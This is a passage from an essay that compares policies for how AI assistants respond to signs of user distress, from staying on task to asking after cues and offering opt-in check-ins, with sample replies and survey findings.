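However, such check-ins mostly reach people who already know that something is wrong. Everyone Purohit and Heuer interviewed had a diagnosis and had been in therapy, so check-ins would identify no new cases among them. A student who half suspects depression but wants to get through exams first would probably leave the feature off. Other people would never hear of it, as seems to have happened with Trusted Contact.

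Regular check-ins might also make people depend on the assistant. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots encouraged them to keep talking tended to rely on AI more, although people who rely on a chatbot also give it more chances to encourage them. A company could reduce the risk by ending the check-ins after a few weeks unless the user renews them.

### A questionnaire for everyone

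Letters to the Guardian in spring 2026 proposed that chatbots give users the PHQ-9 and a suicide-risk scale before conversations. A man with anxiety similarly complained to Purohit and Heuer that while doctors use a questionnaire to see where a patient falls on a scale, ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind".

He was talking about users who have already brought up a mental health problem. An assistant has good reason to offer those users a questionnaire, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who has only asked for a recipe.

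The best argument for giving everyone a questionnaire, even someone asking for a recipe, is that it could find people who show no sign of distress and would never switch on a check-in. None of the other four policies could do that. A questionnaire would also single nobody out.

But if the Canadian estimate held for an assistant's users and they all answered honestly, the PHQ-9 would flag 220,000 people in every million, and 130,000 of them would not be depressed. Among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, it would wrongly flag 117 million. For the people flagged correctly, DISCOVER gives little reason to think that seeing a score would help. Many users would presumably click any answer to get the help they asked for, which would make the results even less accurate.

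A suicide-risk score from before the conversation may also soon be out of date. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a person can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation. They also report that specialists disagree about whether to assign people risk levels at all. People labelled low-risk may act on thoughts they never expressed, and others labelled high-risk may suffer in a psychiatric system they no longer need.

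### What the three users would see

The table below shows what each policy might produce for the three example users. In the last column, the assistant's decision to answer the factual question is separate from what it says about the user.

| Policy | Wants a spreadsheet formula | Has a threatening boss | Lost a job, then asked a worrying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the task | The formula | The working code | An answer or a refusal, with no comment on the user |
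| Respond to what users say | The formula | The code, then "I hope that gets your boss off your back." | "I'm sorry about your job," then an answer |
| Ask after a cue | The formula | The code, then "You said your boss might fire you over this. How are you holding up?" | "I'm sorry about your job. That and your question together worry me a little. Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" |
| Check-ins, if switched on | The formula, and at the chosen time: "It's your Friday check-in. How has the week been?" | The code, and the same message on Friday | An answer, and the same message on Friday |
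| Questionnaire for everyone | "Before we start, how often in the past two weeks have you felt down or hopeless?" and eight more questions | The same nine questions, while the deadline gets closer | The same nine questions, before the user has mentioned the job |

Four of the policies are nearly identical for the person with the spreadsheet, and only the questionnaire interrupts their work. The programmer gets either a friendly remark or a question, and the choice probably doesn't matter much.

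The choice of policy matters a great deal for the person who lost a job. Asking after a cue is the only policy that responds to the job loss and the question together. Responding to what users say produces sympathy followed by an answer, which OpenAI's Model Spec classes as a violation. The check-in may come days too late, while the questionnaire comes too early, since someone who lost their job yesterday could truthfully report that most of the past two weeks went well.

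A company can combine policies. For example, its assistant can check in with users who want check-ins and also ask other users a question after a strong cue.

### How to word the question

Suppose the assistant does ask the programmer about the stress. It could begin like this:

"It sounds like you're struggling with anxiety. We can take a moment before we look at the code. Are you sleeping? Do you have someone to talk to?"

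Or it could fix the code first and then add:

"The script runs now. Row 40 was missing a date. You mentioned your boss might fire you over this, so how are you holding up? You don't have to answer if you'd rather move on."

The second reply is much better. It finishes the task first, which is also the kindest thing the assistant can do, because the broken code is causing the stress. It names the remark that prompted the question, so the programmer doesn't have to wonder what the assistant has inferred and can reply, for example, that the boss says this every week. It asks only one question, which the programmer can easily ignore.

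If the programmer ignores the question, the assistant shouldn't ask again unless something new and more worrying comes up. Varadarajan and colleagues found that 81% of their participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64% of those people thought an AI should not reply that way. People who got more of these replies also reported worse outcomes after their conversations. I would therefore be wary of Whiteside's suggestion that a chatbot repeat "I'm a machine. Real human connection matters" every time. The message is true and worth saying, but it may sound scripted after several repetitions.

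For the person who lost a job, the assistant should ask about distress before it answers the factual question, because the answer could be dangerous and the person's reply affects whether to give it. The assistant should also ask directly, because a question like "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" encourages the person to say no.

What the assistant says after a yes probably matters more than how it asked. It could reply:

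"I'm glad you told me. Do you think you might act on this today? If so, please call or text 988 now, or your local emergency number if you're outside the US. Is there someone you trust who could be with you tonight? I can help you write to them."

Some evidence supports offering to help users write to a friend. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who received suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting somebody they trusted. Suggestions to contact a professional or crisis service had no detectable link with contacting either a professional or a trusted person, though almost everyone who received one approved of it. The survey doesn't show that the suggestions caused people to reach out, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest contacting friends to people who mention having some. But helping someone write a short message is easy, and few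 helpline banners do it.

The assistant should also ask what makes getting help difficult, because a helpline number alone won't solve some of these problems. One participant was afraid to confide in a professional because, if they went into hospital, nobody could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Acknowledging the person and then showing crisis resources ranked highest. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

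Participants at higher risk had a weaker preference for replies that offered resources or a human. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked these replies 1.3 places higher, on average, than replies that kept the conversation going. For those with two or more signs of high risk, the gap was only 0.07 places. Whiteside wants chatbots to push harder towards human contact as distress rises, and she may well be right about what keeps people safe. But if an assistant pushes hardest on the people who least want it, they could stop talking to it. It should therefore explain what will happen if they call, and keep talking with them while they decide.

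All these preferences come from people who had already chosen to discuss their feelings with AI, so people who came for help with code may not share them.

### When the setting changes

A weaker cue is enough to justify asking a teenager about distress, and an assistant should also try harder to involve an adult the teenager trusts. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on "warm handoffs", in which one professional personally introduces a patient to the next. For adolescents with depression or anxiety, these worked significantly better than electronic referrals. An assistant can't make that introduction, but it can help a 15-year-old work out what to say to a school counsellor.

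Daily check-ins are harder to recommend for teenagers because the school programmes had mixed results. Users can lie about their age, so a company often doesn't know which of them are teenagers. Its default question therefore needs to suit teenagers as well as adults.

On a work account that the employer can read, a sympathetic remark is safer than a question. After a strong sign of distress, the assistant should still ask, but also say something like "Your company may be able to see this conversation, so you might prefer to talk somewhere else", and give a contact outside the company. Employers shouldn't be able to switch on check-ins or questionnaires for their staff, because an employee can't freely refuse a question from the employer's software.

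A coding agent is a different case because it may work for hours with nobody watching. If the programmer wrote about the boss in the instructions and then left, a question halfway through the job would either go unread or delay the work they are worried about. The agent should finish the job and, if it says anything about the distress, put one kind sentence in its final summary.

An agent may also find cues that its user did not write. A bleak comment in a shared code file could be a colleague's old joke. Reporting it to the user would expose the colleague, and questioning the user about it would make no sense, so the agent should normally ignore it. But if the agent finds a recent note that reads like a farewell, it should stop and show the note to the person who started the job. It shouldn't contact anyone else on its own, because it knows very little about who wrote the note or why.

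People disagree about how much an assistant should remember. One person told Varadarajan and colleagues that ChatGPT often forgets what they tell it, "and then they feel worse too", in the researchers' words. Shi and colleagues think that memory between emotionally supportive conversations speeds up attachment, and they want regulators to cap that memory. One person interviewed by Purohit and Heuer liked being remembered but wanted to choose what the assistant kept.

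Letting users choose, and having the assistant remember their choice, seems the best compromise. If the programmer says on Monday that they would rather not talk about the boss, the assistant should remember that on Thursday. It can keep a note that reads only "prefers not to discuss stress at work", without storing any guess about the programmer's mental health. The programmer should be able to see and delete this note. If there is a strong new cue, the assistant should still ask, because declining to talk about a bad boss isn't the same as refusing help in an emergency.
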